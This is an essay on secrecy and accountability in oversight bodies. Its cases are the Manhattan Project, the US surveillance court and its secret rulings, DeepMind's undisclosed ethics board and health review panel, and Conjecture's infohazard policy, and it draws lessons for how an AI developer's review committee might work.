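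The project had many real leaks. The Federation of American Scientists, in *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014), takes that figure from a declassified volume of the project's official history. Many of the leaks came from carelessness, but the Soviet Union was also spying. By February 1943 American agents knew that it was getting information from the Berkeley laboratory, and in 1944 they caught another spy's contacts in Chicago. They did not discover the most damaging espionage, at the Los Alamos laboratory, until after the war. One of the spies there, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, remained free until 1950.

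People sometimes say that the project was hidden from Congress but not from Stalin. The dates largely support this. The Soviet Union was receiving information from inside the project at least a year before Rayburn's briefing. By the summer of 1945, the only members of Congress who officially knew about the project, out of 531, were the seven leaders and the five members who had toured Tennessee. But the secrecy was mainly meant to keep the project from Germany and Japan, and American counterintelligence found no sign that either had spied on it. The known Soviet sources were scientists and other staff, some of whom had passed security checks. Withholding information from Congress did nothing to stop them, but sharing more of it might have helped the Germans.

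### Secrecy in a short emergency

The case for secrecy was strong in 1942. The Military Policy Committee thought that Germany might be as much as a year ahead, and admitted that it had almost no real information about the German program. If the Germans had learned how seriously the Americans took the bomb, they might have worked harder to build one themselves. Secrecy also preserved the chance of surprise.

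This case for secrecy was weaker by the time the Interim Committee met. Germany had surrendered three weeks earlier, and the Military Policy Committee had never considered Japan a serious competitor. Surprise was still a reason to hide the bomb from Japan, but the Chicago scientists already knew about it, so this was a weak reason to deny them a hearing.

The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz argued in a 1989 essay, *The Weapon of Openness*, that secrecy works for a short time and then damages an institution. In open science, powerful people's mistaken ideas are exposed to public criticism. In a secret project nobody can call in outside experts to settle a dispute, so the side with more political strength tends to win, and waste and corruption are easier to hide. A new secret project avoids these problems at first because its people bring the habits of open science with them and stay honest under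 the pressure of the emergency. Kantrowitz thought that the United States would have done much worse if it had entered the war with an established system of secrecy.

Some of the scientists thought secrecy was already doing harm. Groves had divided the work so that each person knew only what the job required. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress after the war that this had delayed the bomb by eighteen months. Groves believed it had made people more efficient by keeping them to their own tasks. Franck conceded that the Army had to be strict, but said the "stiff price" was wasted talent and lost time.

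Secrecy outlasted the war. Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the 1946 law that put nuclear weapons under civilian control, became chairman of the congressional committee that oversaw them in 1949. *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy*, by the Federation of American Scientists, describes a speech that year in which he said he did not know how many bombs the country had. The reporter Tim Weiner has traced the "black budget", the secret part of US military and intelligence spending, to the "expediting production" money of 1944.

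None of this proves that secret institutions decay. Kantrowitz gave few examples, and agencies such as the National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes, have done advanced technical work in secret for decades without an obvious decline. Secrecy is also not the only reason for weak oversight. Representative John Garamendi (2026), in *How Congress Can Stop Worrying and Learn to Govern the Bomb*, attributes it partly to how Congress is organised. There is better evidence for the other half of the argument, that a habit of secrecy is hard to end after the emergency is over.

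### Why an AI company is a different case

The former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo is among those who have compared AI development to the Manhattan Project, now a common comparison. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) gives several reasons why the same secrecy would be difficult now. More organisations are racing to develop the technology, and engineers who dislike living on a closed site can join a competitor. Anybody with unrestricted access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can easily copy them. Once a model is on sale, rivals can also learn from its answers. Strict isolation might be practical for the small teams that handle the weights directly, but hardly for a whole company.

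Stimson and Marshall held public office and answered to an elected president, who approved the main decisions himself. A company's secret committee would instead answer to its executives or directors, who may have money at stake. Wartime censors could also ask the whole American press to stay quiet, and the press mostly complied.

An AI company also conceals less by keeping its committee secret. In 1943, news that a Military Policy Committee on Atomic Fission Bombs existed would have revealed the project, whereas the public already knows that the leading AI companies are training more powerful models. Stimson had little reason to go on hiding his committees once Hiroshima had revealed the project, but an AI company's committee could stay secret long after the model's release.

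## The US surveillance court: a known court with secret rulings

Outsiders could not object to the Interim Committee's advice because they did not know it existed. Congress tried a different arrangement in 1978 when it created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. Congressional investigators had found that intelligence agencies had spied on American political activists for decades without seeking a judge's approval. According to CNN's *Spy Court Fast Facts* (2026), the court oversees and authorises surveillance under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA).

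The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which created the court, is public, and so are the names of the court's eleven judges, all appointed by the chief justice of the United States. The court's list, *Current and Past Members* (2026), gives each judge's home district and term. But the hearings are closed, normally only the government takes part, and the government classifies the rulings. Until 2013 the public had seen only a handful of the court's opinions.

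### One application from start to finish

Suppose the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) wants to tap the phone of an engineer it suspects of working for a foreign government. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), the application must identify or describe the target, state under oath the facts behind the suspicion, specify what the FBI wants to collect and for how long, and propose limits on collecting information about Americans. The court must then find probable cause, a reasonable basis in fact, to believe that the engineer is an agent of a foreign power.

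Reggie Walton (2013), then the court's presiding judge, described the next steps in his *October 11, 2013 letter to Ranking Member Grassley* and an earlier letter enclosed with it. The Justice Department sends a proposed application at least seven days before it wants a ruling. A lawyer on the court's staff checks it, calls the department with questions and writes an analysis of its weaknesses. The judge on duty in Washington that week reads both documents and forms a preliminary view, which the staff lawyer relays to the government.

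The government can then add facts, narrow its request, ask for a hearing or drop the matter. If it files a final application, the judge can approve it, shorten the surveillance period or order the FBI to report back. A judge who refuses must give written reasons. A Justice Department lawyer and a witness from the agency attend any hearing. Nobody represents the engineer, who will probably never find out about the hearing.

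If the FBI breaks the terms of the order, the government must notify the court immediately. Walton told the *Washington Post* in 2013 that the court could not investigate such violations itself and had to rely on what the government reported.

### The approval rate

The Justice Department's annual reports to Congress show that the court refused 11 of more than 33,900 applications between 1979 and 2012. Critics concluded that the court was a rubber stamp.

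Walton replied that these figures covered only final applications. The government often changed or withdrew a proposal after hearing that a judge would not approve it. If the government proposed 100 wiretaps, changed 24 at the court's insistence and dropped two that a judge was going to refuse, the reports would show 98 applications and 98 approvals.

In July 2013 the court began its own count of how often its questions or actions led to substantive changes, either to the information the government supplied or to the powers it received. Over three months, this happened in 24.4% of matters. Walton thought the period was typical, but admitted that it "can be a judgment call" whether a change was substantial and whether the court had caused it.

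He also pointed out that judges in ordinary criminal cases hardly ever refuse wiretaps. Between 2008 and 2012 they turned down five of 13,593 requests, a rate similar to the surveillance court's. A high approval rate is therefore weak evidence against the court. But prosecutors normally have to tell the target of a criminal wiretap about it afterwards, and a defendant can challenge the application in court. This gives police a reason to get their facts right that the FBI mostly lacks in intelligence cases.

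The 24.4% figure suggests that somebody was reading the applications closely, but it doesn't show whether the government left out any facts. The argument has continued, and a former chief judge was still denying in March 2026 that the court was a rubber stamp (MLex, 2026).

### Telephone records and secret law

On 5 June 2013 the *Guardian* published one of the court's orders, leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA). It required part of the telephone company Verizon to hand over daily records of all its customers' calls, showing the numbers, times and lengths of calls but not what anyone said. According to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which sued for the court's opinions, the order was part of a programme that covered all the major telephone companies and had run in secret for nearly a decade.

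The programme's legal basis was Section 215 of the Patriot Act, passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which let the FBI obtain records "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. The court accepted that practically every American's call records were relevant, because the NSA needed the whole collection to search it for a suspect's unknown contacts. The Federation of American Scientists' document index includes a May 2006 order approving the programme. The court did not explain its reading of the law in a full opinion until August 2013, after the leak.

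Hardly anyone could contest this reading. The customers did not know about it. The companies could have challenged their orders, but Walton reported in July 2013 that no recipient of such an order for records had ever done so. Senator Ron Wyden, who sat on the Intelligence Committee, had warned since 2011 that the government was relying on a secret interpretation of the Patriot Act, but he could not say what it was.

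The interpretation of Section 215 was secret, so someone could study the statute closely without learning what the government took it to permit. Critics call this secret law, meaning a binding interpretation that the people it affects cannot read. It differs from a secret wiretap, which applies a public rule to a person whose name is secret.

The programme's defenders replied that judges had approved it and that the government had sent Congress classified reports on it before lawmakers renewed the Patriot Act. A harder point to answer, also in their favour, is that publishing the interpretation in 2006 would have revealed the programme. The government released the August 2013 opinion within weeks, but by then the programme was no longer a secret.

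The programme seems to have been less valuable than this secrecy implied. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, reported in 2014 that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records made a concrete difference to a terrorism investigation. In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled that Section 215 had never authorised the programme. A lower court had earlier found it lawful, so the secret interpretation was at least arguable. But that interpretation had stood for seven years with no opposing party, and the appeals court rejected it within two years of its being challenged.

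### The reforms of 2015

In June 2015 Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended the bulk collection of phone records and made three changes to the court.

The first gave the court outside advocates. According to Walton, FISA had provided no way for the court to invite views from outside the government. The court must now have at least five people available to advise it, with security clearances where needed. According to *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC)*, by the privacy group EPIC, the court must appoint one of them when a case involves a new or significant interpretation of the law, unless it explains why that would be inappropriate. It may also appoint one in other cases.

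The court had twelve such advocates in 2023. Its current list, *Individuals Designated as Eligible to Serve as an Amicus Curiae*, has ten, of whom six are lawyers and four are technical specialists. Two of the lawyers joined in February 2026. The advocates take part only when a judge appoints them, and they advise the judge and do not represent the target.

The second change requires the government to review significant opinions and release as much of them as it can. Older opinions came out slowly. The Intercept (2016) reported that the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, had counted 25 to 30 significant opinions and orders from 2003 to 2013 that were still classified.

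The ACLU argued that the Constitution gives the public a right to read the court's opinions. The Justice Department answered that only the executive branch could release them, according to Reason's *Secret Surveillance Warrants Remain Secret*. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2021. Two justices from opposite wings, Neil Gorsuch and Sonia Sotomayor, dissented.

The third change was better statistics. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities* lists how many applications the court granted, modified and denied each year. It also names the advocates the court appointed and counts the times the court found an appointment inappropriate. The report for 2024 records 352 applications. The Justice Department explains that the courts' office counts proposed applications, while the department's own figures cover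 final ones. The new numbers therefore partly resolve Walton's complaint about the old ones.

A 2024 law also lets some members of Congress attend the court's proceedings. The Record obtained a list of about two dozen people who may attend, including the party leaders and the heads of the intelligence and judiciary committees, who can send staff instead. A bill before the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) in April 2026 would require the attorney general to revoke the existing procedures for these visits.

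| Part of the court | Before June 2013 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Existence and members | Public | Public |
| Rules of procedure | Public | Public |
| Interpretations of the law | Secret, with a few exceptions | Major ones due for release, with redactions |
| Hearings | Closed, almost always with the government alone | Closed, with an outside advocate in some cases |
| Decisions | Yearly totals for final applications | Yearly totals for proposed applications as well |
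| Evidence | Secret | Secret |

### Errors the court did not catch

None of these reforms involved checking applications against the FBI's files. The Justice Department's inspector general, an internal watchdog with access to those files, began doing so after a political dispute over the wiretapping of Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign.

The inspector general's report of December 2019 found 17 significant errors or omissions in the four applications to wiretap Page. For example, the FBI had not told the court that Page had been an approved contact of another US agency and that he had told that agency about his dealings with Russian intelligence officers. A different judge had approved each application. The Justice Department later conceded that at least the last two applications had lacked a valid basis.

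The inspector general then checked whether Page's case was unusual by reviewing 29 applications from eight FBI field offices. FBI rules require agents to keep a file of documents supporting each factual claim. In March 2020 the inspector general reported that the FBI could not find this file for four of the applications. The other 25 all contained apparent errors or unsupported statements, about 20 each on average.

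The FBI and the Justice Department reviewed the same 29 applications and told the court they had found 209 errors, four of which they considered material. In September 2021 the inspector general's final audit found more than 400 breaches of the filing rules, and missing or incomplete files for about 180 of the more than 7,000 applications since 2015.

These numbers need careful interpretation because a missing document does not make a statement false, and the inspector general did not choose the 29 applications at random. By the government's own count, most of the errors would not have changed a ruling. Even so, this is a poor result for a process in which the judge has only the government's account. The errors in Page's case were far more serious than those typical of the sample, and they came to light only because the case was so politically controversial.

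The court was angry about the Page findings. The Federation of American Scientists lists a December 2019 order in which the court told the government to explain how it would make applications accurate, and a March 2020 order requiring further measures. The court had dealt with government failures before. In 2000 the government admitted to the court that it had made errors in about 75 applications, and the FBI introduced its file rules the following year. In 2009 the government told the court that the NSA had been searching the phone records in ways the court had forbidden, and for several months the court made the agency seek approval case by case.

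An outside advocate would probably not have caught the errors in Page's case. The applications to surveil him raised no new question of law, and the judges appointed no advocate.

### The secret ruling of March 2026

In practice, the release of important opinions has depended on the executive branch's cooperation. A ruling of 17 March 2026 concerned Section 702 of FISA, which lets agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies, including messages that Americans send them. The court reviews the programme's procedures once a year but does not approve individual targets.

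The public learned of the approval in April, when three unnamed people told reporters about it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Secretive Court Backs Extension of Spy Power as Law Lapse Looms* (2026). VPNLab.io's *Senators say the Trump administration is illegally hiding a FISA court ruling* (2026), which summarises a *WIRED* article, later reported that the court objected to filters that analysts used to retrieve Americans' messages without the required approvals, written justifications or records, but still approved the programme for another year. The Justice Department is appealing against parts of the ruling.

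The government must publish significant opinions within 180 days (Baratta, 2026, *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*). It released the previous year's opinion, with redactions, on 12 September 2025, but missed the 13 September deadline in 2026.

Congress needed the ruling sooner than that, because Section 702 was about to expire. In an April letter, the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked for the ruling to be released within 15 days to inform the debate (*Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate*, 2026). In June Wyden (2026) told colleagues that the ruling described "serious abuses", but he could set out the findings only in a classified letter, which they had to read in a secure office.

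Section 702 lapsed on 12 June. According to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), collection continues because the law lets a yearly approval run until it expires, and the current one expires in March 2027. The programme's authority now rests on a ruling that the public cannot read. EPIC sued to obtain the ruling on 24 November, while intelligence officials were pressing Congress to restore the law. Schneier (2026), in *Sen. Wyden Warns of Another Section 702 Abuse*, reports a similar dispute, quoting Wyden on "another example of secret law" that he has asked successive administrations to declassify.

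Published statistics did not make up for the missing ruling. VPNLab.io reports that agency fact sheets from March 2026 gave a 98.9% compliance rate for FBI searches of Americans without mentioning the court's objections. A year earlier, the Justice Department had told the court that one FBI filter had been running searches that nobody counted, and a compliance rate based on recorded searches would leave those out.

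### Applying the court's experience to AI

The court can publish its rules because they do not identify targets. A spy who reads that the FBI needs probable cause does not learn whether the FBI is listening to him. The same goes for the rule at Norbury, the imaginary medicines company, against models that could help a novice make a chemical weapon.

But Norbury would also have to publish how its committee interpreted the rule. Suppose the committee decided that "help" meant supplying a complete recipe, so that a model that corrected a novice's mistakes could pass. The published rule would then mislead everyone who relied on it, much as the text of Section 215 did. The March 2026 ruling suggests that Norbury's managers should not control when such decisions are published.

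Norbury could also copy the cleared advocates by giving an outside toxicologist full access and the job of arguing against approval. The project would then have an opponent while staying secret. The toxicologist should take part by default, because a committee that calls an opponent only when it sees a difficulty will hear no opposing argument about the difficulties it overlooks. Someone would also have to check the test results the committee receives against the original records, as the inspector general did with the FBI's files.

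Yearly totals would be useful only if they included requests that Norbury's staff had withdrawn or rewritten after a warning from the committee. They could also reveal more than the court's totals do. One refusal among 352 applications identifies nobody, but if Norbury has three projects, a rival might guess which one the refusal concerned. A regulator could reduce this risk by publishing combined figures for several developers.

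The comparison is weakest in what the two bodies would review. A judge decides whether the person and telephone described in an application meet the standard in a statute, and the order expires on a set date. A model's abilities can change during training, and Norbury may not know what they are when it asks for approval. The yearly review of Section 702 is a closer match because the judges examine a continuing programme, but they still depend on the government to tell them what its tools do. An AI committee would depend on a developer that might not know what its own model can do, so it would need people who could test the model.

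## Google DeepMind's ethics board: a body that kept its members secret

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, confirmed that it had an ethics board, but for years it would not say who sat on it, what it discussed or whether it had ever met. The surveillance court also withholds many of its rulings, but it publishes its judges' names.

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a program that could do any intellectual task at least as well as a person.

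### A condition of the sale

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. According to *Google on Artificial-Intelligence Panic* (Mizroch, 2015), the terms of the sale required Google to set up an ethics and safety board and barred it from letting anyone use DeepMind's work for military or intelligence purposes.

Jaan Tallinn, an early DeepMind investor who had not taken part in the negotiations, told The Guardian that Google's offer was not the best financially, and that DeepMind accepted it partly because Google promised a "neutral" board. According to a LessWrong review of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 book about Hassabis and DeepMind, Suleyman pressed Google hardest for the board.

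Neither company confirmed the board's existence when they announced the sale. The public learned of it through a leak to The Information, a technology news site. Google had bought seven robotics companies the month before, including one with US military contracts, and people speculated that it was building a robot army. In *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board*, the philosophers Lin and Selinger (2014) repeated that rumour but pointed out that Google might just want a better search engine. They also asked whether the board was a basic precaution or a last attempt to save humanity from extinction.

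Publishing the board's mandate could have answered that question. It probably would not have revealed any secrets, since Hassabis had been speaking publicly about building AGI since 2010.

### The reasons given for secrecy

In 2015 Suleyman refused to tell Mizroch who the members were, how the company chose them or what powers they had. He said the company would publish the information "in due course". When Mizroch asked why it was secret, Suleyman answered, "That's what I said to Larry", meaning Google's co-founder Larry Page, and added that "fundamentally we remain a corporation". He seems to have argued for publication and lost. Nature World News (2016) also reported that he had wanted to publish the names.

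Hassabis gave reporters a fuller explanation in January 2016, saying that the board was internal and discussed confidential matters, that its members were still learning about the issues, and that nothing worth announcing had happened yet. That spring, according to Technology Review's *How Google Plans to Solve Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he expected the names to come out "shortly" and said DeepMind was nowhere near anything worrying. In January 2017 a spokesperson was still telling The Guardian that outside experts needed time to get up to speed.

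By October 2017 DeepMind had started a separate research group on AI and society and promised to publish all of its work. But Quartz's *DeepMind now has two ethics groups* reported no sign that the new group would examine DeepMind itself. Suleyman said the secret board was concerned with AGI, a problem he thought would take 10 to 30 years to solve.

Nick Bostrom defended the company's silence. He told The Guardian that it was more important to set up a board with such long-term concerns well than to do it quickly. He also said he could think of no other case where a small group had got a large buyer to accept such a mechanism.

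None of this explains why the names had to be secret, though it might justify private discussions or a lack of news. In 2014 Google appointed an advisory council on the "right to be forgotten", a European rule about removing search results, and made both its membership and its meetings public. Lucid.AI, a small company in Texas, had a six-person ethics board with publicly known members. And if DeepMind's board really had nothing sensitive to discuss in 2016, naming its members then would have carried the least risk.

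### One meeting at SpaceX

Most of what outsiders know about the board's activity concerns a single meeting in 2015. Walter Isaacson describes it in his biography of Elon Musk, in an extract that Time published in 2023. Musk, an early investor in DeepMind, had tried and failed to stop Google from buying it. Google's Larry Page then agreed to create a "safety council" with Musk as a member.

The council met at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Page and Hassabis attended, along with Google's chairman Eric Schmidt, the investor Reid Hoffman and a few others. Isaacson writes that it never met again and that Musk thought it was a sham. Isaacson does not call it the ethics board, but it came out of the same sale and had the same purpose, so it was almost certainly the board Google had promised.

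Musk did not want Page to control AI, and in December 2015 he helped found OpenAI to compete with Google, so his opinion of the council deserves little weight. The claim that the council met only once is more useful, because Google could refute it by giving the date of a second meeting.

Musk's place on the council also created a conflict of interest. Within months of the SpaceX meeting, he and Hoffman, who had both attended, were backing a competitor, OpenAI, with Hoffman among its first donors. If Google had published the names, reporters would have spotted the conflict as soon as OpenAI announced its founders.

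If Isaacson is right, Hassabis's comment in January 2016 that the board was "progressing very well" came after its only meeting. Perhaps he meant that DeepMind was recruiting new members, which would fit what the spokesperson said a year later about bringing in independent experts. But three years after the sale, the company still had not mentioned anything the board had done.

### The review agreement and Project Mario

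In March 2019, Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a report in *The Economist*'s magazine *1843*, suggested that the board was much more powerful than it had looked. According to the report, DeepMind and Google had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement before the sale. If DeepMind ever created AGI, a panel called the Ethics Board would control the core technology. A person familiar with the deal told Hodson that this gave DeepMind solid legal backing to keep control. Another source said all three founders sat on the panel.

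Hodson interviewed 25 people, most of whom spoke anonymously, but the claim about the contract's strength comes from only one of them. DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement, saying only that ethics oversight had been a priority "from the earliest days".

Futurism took the report to mean that Hassabis and his original team, not Google, controlled the board. That would have protected DeepMind's technology from its parent company, but with three founders judging their own laboratory, the board would have been much less neutral than the one Tallinn remembered.

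DeepMind's managers meanwhile spent years negotiating for more independence, in an effort called Project Mario. They wanted a separate legal structure for their most sensitive research. In late April 2021, DeepMind told its staff that Google had called off the talks, according to Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*, which quotes the *Wall Street Journal*. An ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

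These negotiations cast some doubt on what Hodson's source said. If DeepMind's managers already had an enforceable right to control AGI, they would have had less reason to spend years asking for a new structure. Perhaps the agreement was weaker than the source believed, or covered too little. It applied to a technology that did not exist, and Google and DeepMind could have argued for years over whether a given model counted as AGI.

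In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, to avoid falling behind competitors (Alba and Love, 2023, *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*). Even if the agreement was still in force, it would then have been hard to tell which of the combined unit's models belonged to DeepMind.

Hassabis later told his biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, that he had changed his approach. Alex Turner, in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, quotes him as saying that he had first wanted to make safety "trustless", meaning that it would not depend on anybody's good intentions. He then decided to put his energy into "creating real trust", and wanted to help decide safety issues as they came up. Mallaby's book draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with Hassabis and on interviews with others, according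 to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby's New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind's Demis Hassabis*. The book is therefore a good source on what Hassabis was thinking, though a less independent one on whether he was right.

### How well outsiders guessed

By 2016, curiosity about the board had turned into doubt. Shead (2016) called it "one of the biggest mysteries in tech", and IEET's podcast *Google's DeepMind Ethics Board* (2016) compared it to a unicorn.

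| Year | What some outsiders suspected | What later evidence suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | DeepMind knew of some serious danger | The founders wanted a safeguard for a technology they thought was many years away |
| 2016 | The board might be a myth | It existed, but had apparently met only once |
| 2019 | The founders had legal control of any future AGI | They were still asking for independence, and Google refused it in 2021 |

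The sceptics of 2016, who took the board's silence as a sign of weakness, came closest to the truth, because there was hardly a board. They could not have guessed that there was also a contract. It may have been strong or nearly worthless, and nobody has had to test it in public.

Secrecy probably weakened the founders' position. If Google had publicly promised that an independent board would control AGI, it would have had to break that promise in front of its employees and customers. Instead it ended a private negotiation, and the public learned of it from a newspaper weeks later. But Google might never have agreed to a public promise in 2014, and a private contract may have been the most DeepMind could get.

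### The health panel

DeepMind was far more open about oversight when its work involved hospital patients. Its health division, which Suleyman set up in February 2016, built an app called Streams to warn doctors in Britain's National Health Service when a patient was getting worse. He appointed nine Independent Reviewers to oversee it and published their names. One was Richard Horton, editor of the *Lancet*. Suleyman promised they would be unpaid and free to talk about what they found.

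Julian Huppert, the panel's chair, describes unusually generous terms in *A New model for oversight of technology companies?* The reviewers had no duty of confidentiality. They chose their own subjects, had a budget to commission work, and could see whatever they asked for except confidential patient data. They had to publish a report every year, and DeepMind had no say in its contents.

In its first year the panel hired a security firm to examine everything from the app's code to the physical security of the data centre. The panel published the firm's full report, including a handful of minor failings. Huppert asked Microsoft's health division whether it would do the same, and the division replied that it didn't need to because it knew its software was secure.

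The panel also took its own legal advice on whether DeepMind had broken the law in handling data from the Royal Free Hospital in London. The lawyers concluded that it had not. The Information Commissioner, the UK's data regulator, later agreed, but found serious failings at the hospital. DeepMind paid for the advice, though Huppert thinks it did not know which lawyers the panel had used until afterwards. He says the panel would have published the conclusions whatever they were.

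This candour earned less trust than Huppert had hoped. Journalists were used to companies cleaning up supposedly independent reports before release, so they sometimes assumed the panel had found something much worse than the criticisms it published. In fact, the panel had published everything it found.

Openness also limited what the panel could learn. It could ask DeepMind Health anything, but members who had signed no confidentiality agreement could not hear about some matters at Alphabet, Google's parent company. Alphabet's decision to absorb DeepMind Health into a new division, Google Health, then put an end to the panel. Google announced the move in November 2018, and Hodson found that the partner hospitals had got three days' notice. Engadget's *Google reportedly disbands review panel monitoring DeepMind Health AI* reported in April 2019 that Google had disbanded the panel. Huppert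 says that neither of the groups that took over the work used a similar arrangement.

Mike Bracken, one of the reviewers, had quit in December 2017 because he thought the panel was closer to window-dressing than to real oversight, according to people who spoke to Hodson. They said that he had asked for powers like those of a company's non-executive directors and that Suleyman had scoffed at the idea. DeepMind said it had "no recollection" of this. Huppert replied that the freedom to speak openly was a more radical form of governance than Bracken had expected.

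Both had a point. The panel could expose problems but not order anyone to fix them, although Huppert credits it with several improvements, including better evidence that the products worked and more patient involvement. Outsiders can debate this only because they know the panel's terms, its findings and why a member resigned.

### The council that lasted a week

Google's other public experiment went much worse. In March 2019 it announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, hoping to avoid another backlash like the one over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage (ITPro, *Google scraps embattled AI ethics board after a week*). The council had eight members and was to meet four times that year. Its topics would have included military work and authoritarian governments' use of AI, according to Piper's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response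 to outcry* (2019). Android Authority reported that Google intended to publish summaries of the discussions.

Thousands of Google employees signed a petition to remove one member, Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. They objected to her comments about transgender people and the foundation's scepticism about climate change. The choice of Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company, was also controversial, according to an extract from Piper's article at the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Another member quit.

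On 4 April Google closed the council, saying it "can't function as we wanted". The first meeting was due that month, according to AIwire's *Ethical Dispute Ends Google's AI Ethics Panel* (2019).

Publishing the members' names led to an argument about a few of them that ended the council before it had discussed anything. Other companies could have concluded that it was safer to appoint nobody or to keep the names secret.

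The employees, though, objected mainly to whom Google had chosen, not to the publication of the list. DeepMind had named nine health reviewers without a comparable protest, and Google's council on the right to be forgotten had met in public. Google could have consulted its staff before announcing the names, or replaced one or two members, but it scrapped the whole council.

But choosing better members is hard. The two bodies that went more smoothly had narrow subjects, whereas this one was supposed to advise on AI across all of Google. A council meant to reflect a wide range of political opinion will include people many employees dislike, and one chosen to offend nobody may be too timid to be useful. Consulting privately about candidates would help, as would publishing the final list with fixed terms, so that the company could not drop everyone at the first protest.

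Keeping the names secret would have postponed the fight, perhaps for a long time, but a leak would have started it anyway, and critics would also have complained that Google had hidden the names. DeepMind's board was secret and still not well chosen, since one of its members was about to found a competitor.

The council's power was doubtful too. The researcher Ben Wagner told The Verge that month that companies' ethics principles were mostly non-binding, and that this made it easy for a company to call an issue important and carry on as before. The same article noted that DeepMind had still not revealed who was on its own ethics board.

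### The commitments that lapsed

By 2025 Google DeepMind was somewhat more open about its internal reviewers. That April it described two councils. The Responsibility and Safety Council, co-chaired by chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim and senior director Helen King, reviewed projects against Google's AI principles. The AGI Safety Council, led by Legg, recommended safety measures for AGI. The announcement did not report any decisions by either council, and all three leaders were employees.

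Google had rewritten those principles two months earlier. The 2018 version ruled out AI for weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, and for surveillance that violates international norms. Hassabis co-wrote the 4 February 2025 announcement of a new version without either ban. Turner, who was a research scientist at the company, points out that Hassabis then told an interviewer that "nothing's changed about our principles". If management can change an internal council's rules, the council can apply them faithfully and still approve something they used to forbid.

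The 2025 change was also hard to reconcile with two older commitments. A condition of the 2014 sale barred military and intelligence use, and in 2018 Hassabis signed a public pledge to take no part in developing or using lethal autonomous weapons.

In 2026 the Pentagon pressed AI companies to allow "all lawful use" of their models. Turner wrote a 25-page counterproposal with contract terms and oversight mechanisms, and sent it to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. More junior colleagues looked at it, but the senior staff never got back to Turner afterwards. A few weeks later Google signed an agreement with the Pentagon. Turner learned of it from a group chat and says Google never announced it internally. He left the company on 9 June.

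Turner fought the deal and lost. Because the contract is classified, his description of its terms relies partly on press reports. He concedes that Hassabis may have prevented something worse. But the changes to the company's published principles are on record, and they support his main complaint that its commitments lasted only as long as its leaders wanted to keep them.

He concludes that society needs binding contracts, independent auditors and "review bodies that cannot be quietly dissolved". Publicity would meet only part of that last demand, since Google closed both the health panel and the 2019 council with the press watching. A body also needs a contract or a law that stops the company from abolishing it.

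Hassabis also changed roles in August 2026, when he gave up running Google DeepMind to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. He told staff that AGI was close and that he wanted time for "the big picture", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). He may now have more time for safety questions, but he no longer manages the people who build the models.

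That job went to Koray Kavukcuoglu, who does not have the title of chief executive and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Kavukcuoglu told staff that the mission of building AI responsibly had not changed, and that his main focus was delivering the company's plans for its Gemini AI models. The next Gemini model was already months late.

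## AI research groups that published their rules for secrecy

Google would not say who sat on DeepMind's ethics board or what powers they had. Two smaller organisations kept AI research secret but explained publicly how they decided what to withhold, or at least why they withheld it.

The more detailed account came from Conjecture, a London start-up that worked on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. In July 2022 it published its internal policy on information hazards. The policy covered only information that could bring AGI closer, such as a faster way to train models, and not information that would merely embarrass the company. Conjecture expected its own safety research to turn up hazardous information, because studying how to control a model can also show how to improve it.

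### Conjecture's three levels of secrecy

| Level | Who could know | How a project left this level |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | People on a written list | Every member of the project and a coordinator agreed to make it private |
| Private | Particular groups, such as Conjecture's staff or another safety organisation | Every member agreed to make it public, and so did a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
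| Public | Anyone | Conjecture could try to withdraw it, but assumed that the information was out for good |

A project's leader chose its level of secrecy with an "appointed infohazard coordinator", chief executive Connor Leahy. Anyone could ask to start a project in secret, and Leahy had to justify a refusal. New technical work that might conceivably make AI more capable started out secret.

Every secret or private project had an access document listing who knew about it and anything they were free to tell others. Before adding a person to a secret project, its members had to tell everyone already on the list. If anyone on the list objected, Leahy made the decision. He could also veto a newcomer whom everyone else had accepted.

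Conjecture kept the lists short because a group becomes harder to trust as it grows. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping a secret, there is a 74% chance that all of them will. At 95% each, that falls to 21%. With only five people at 95% each, it is 77%.

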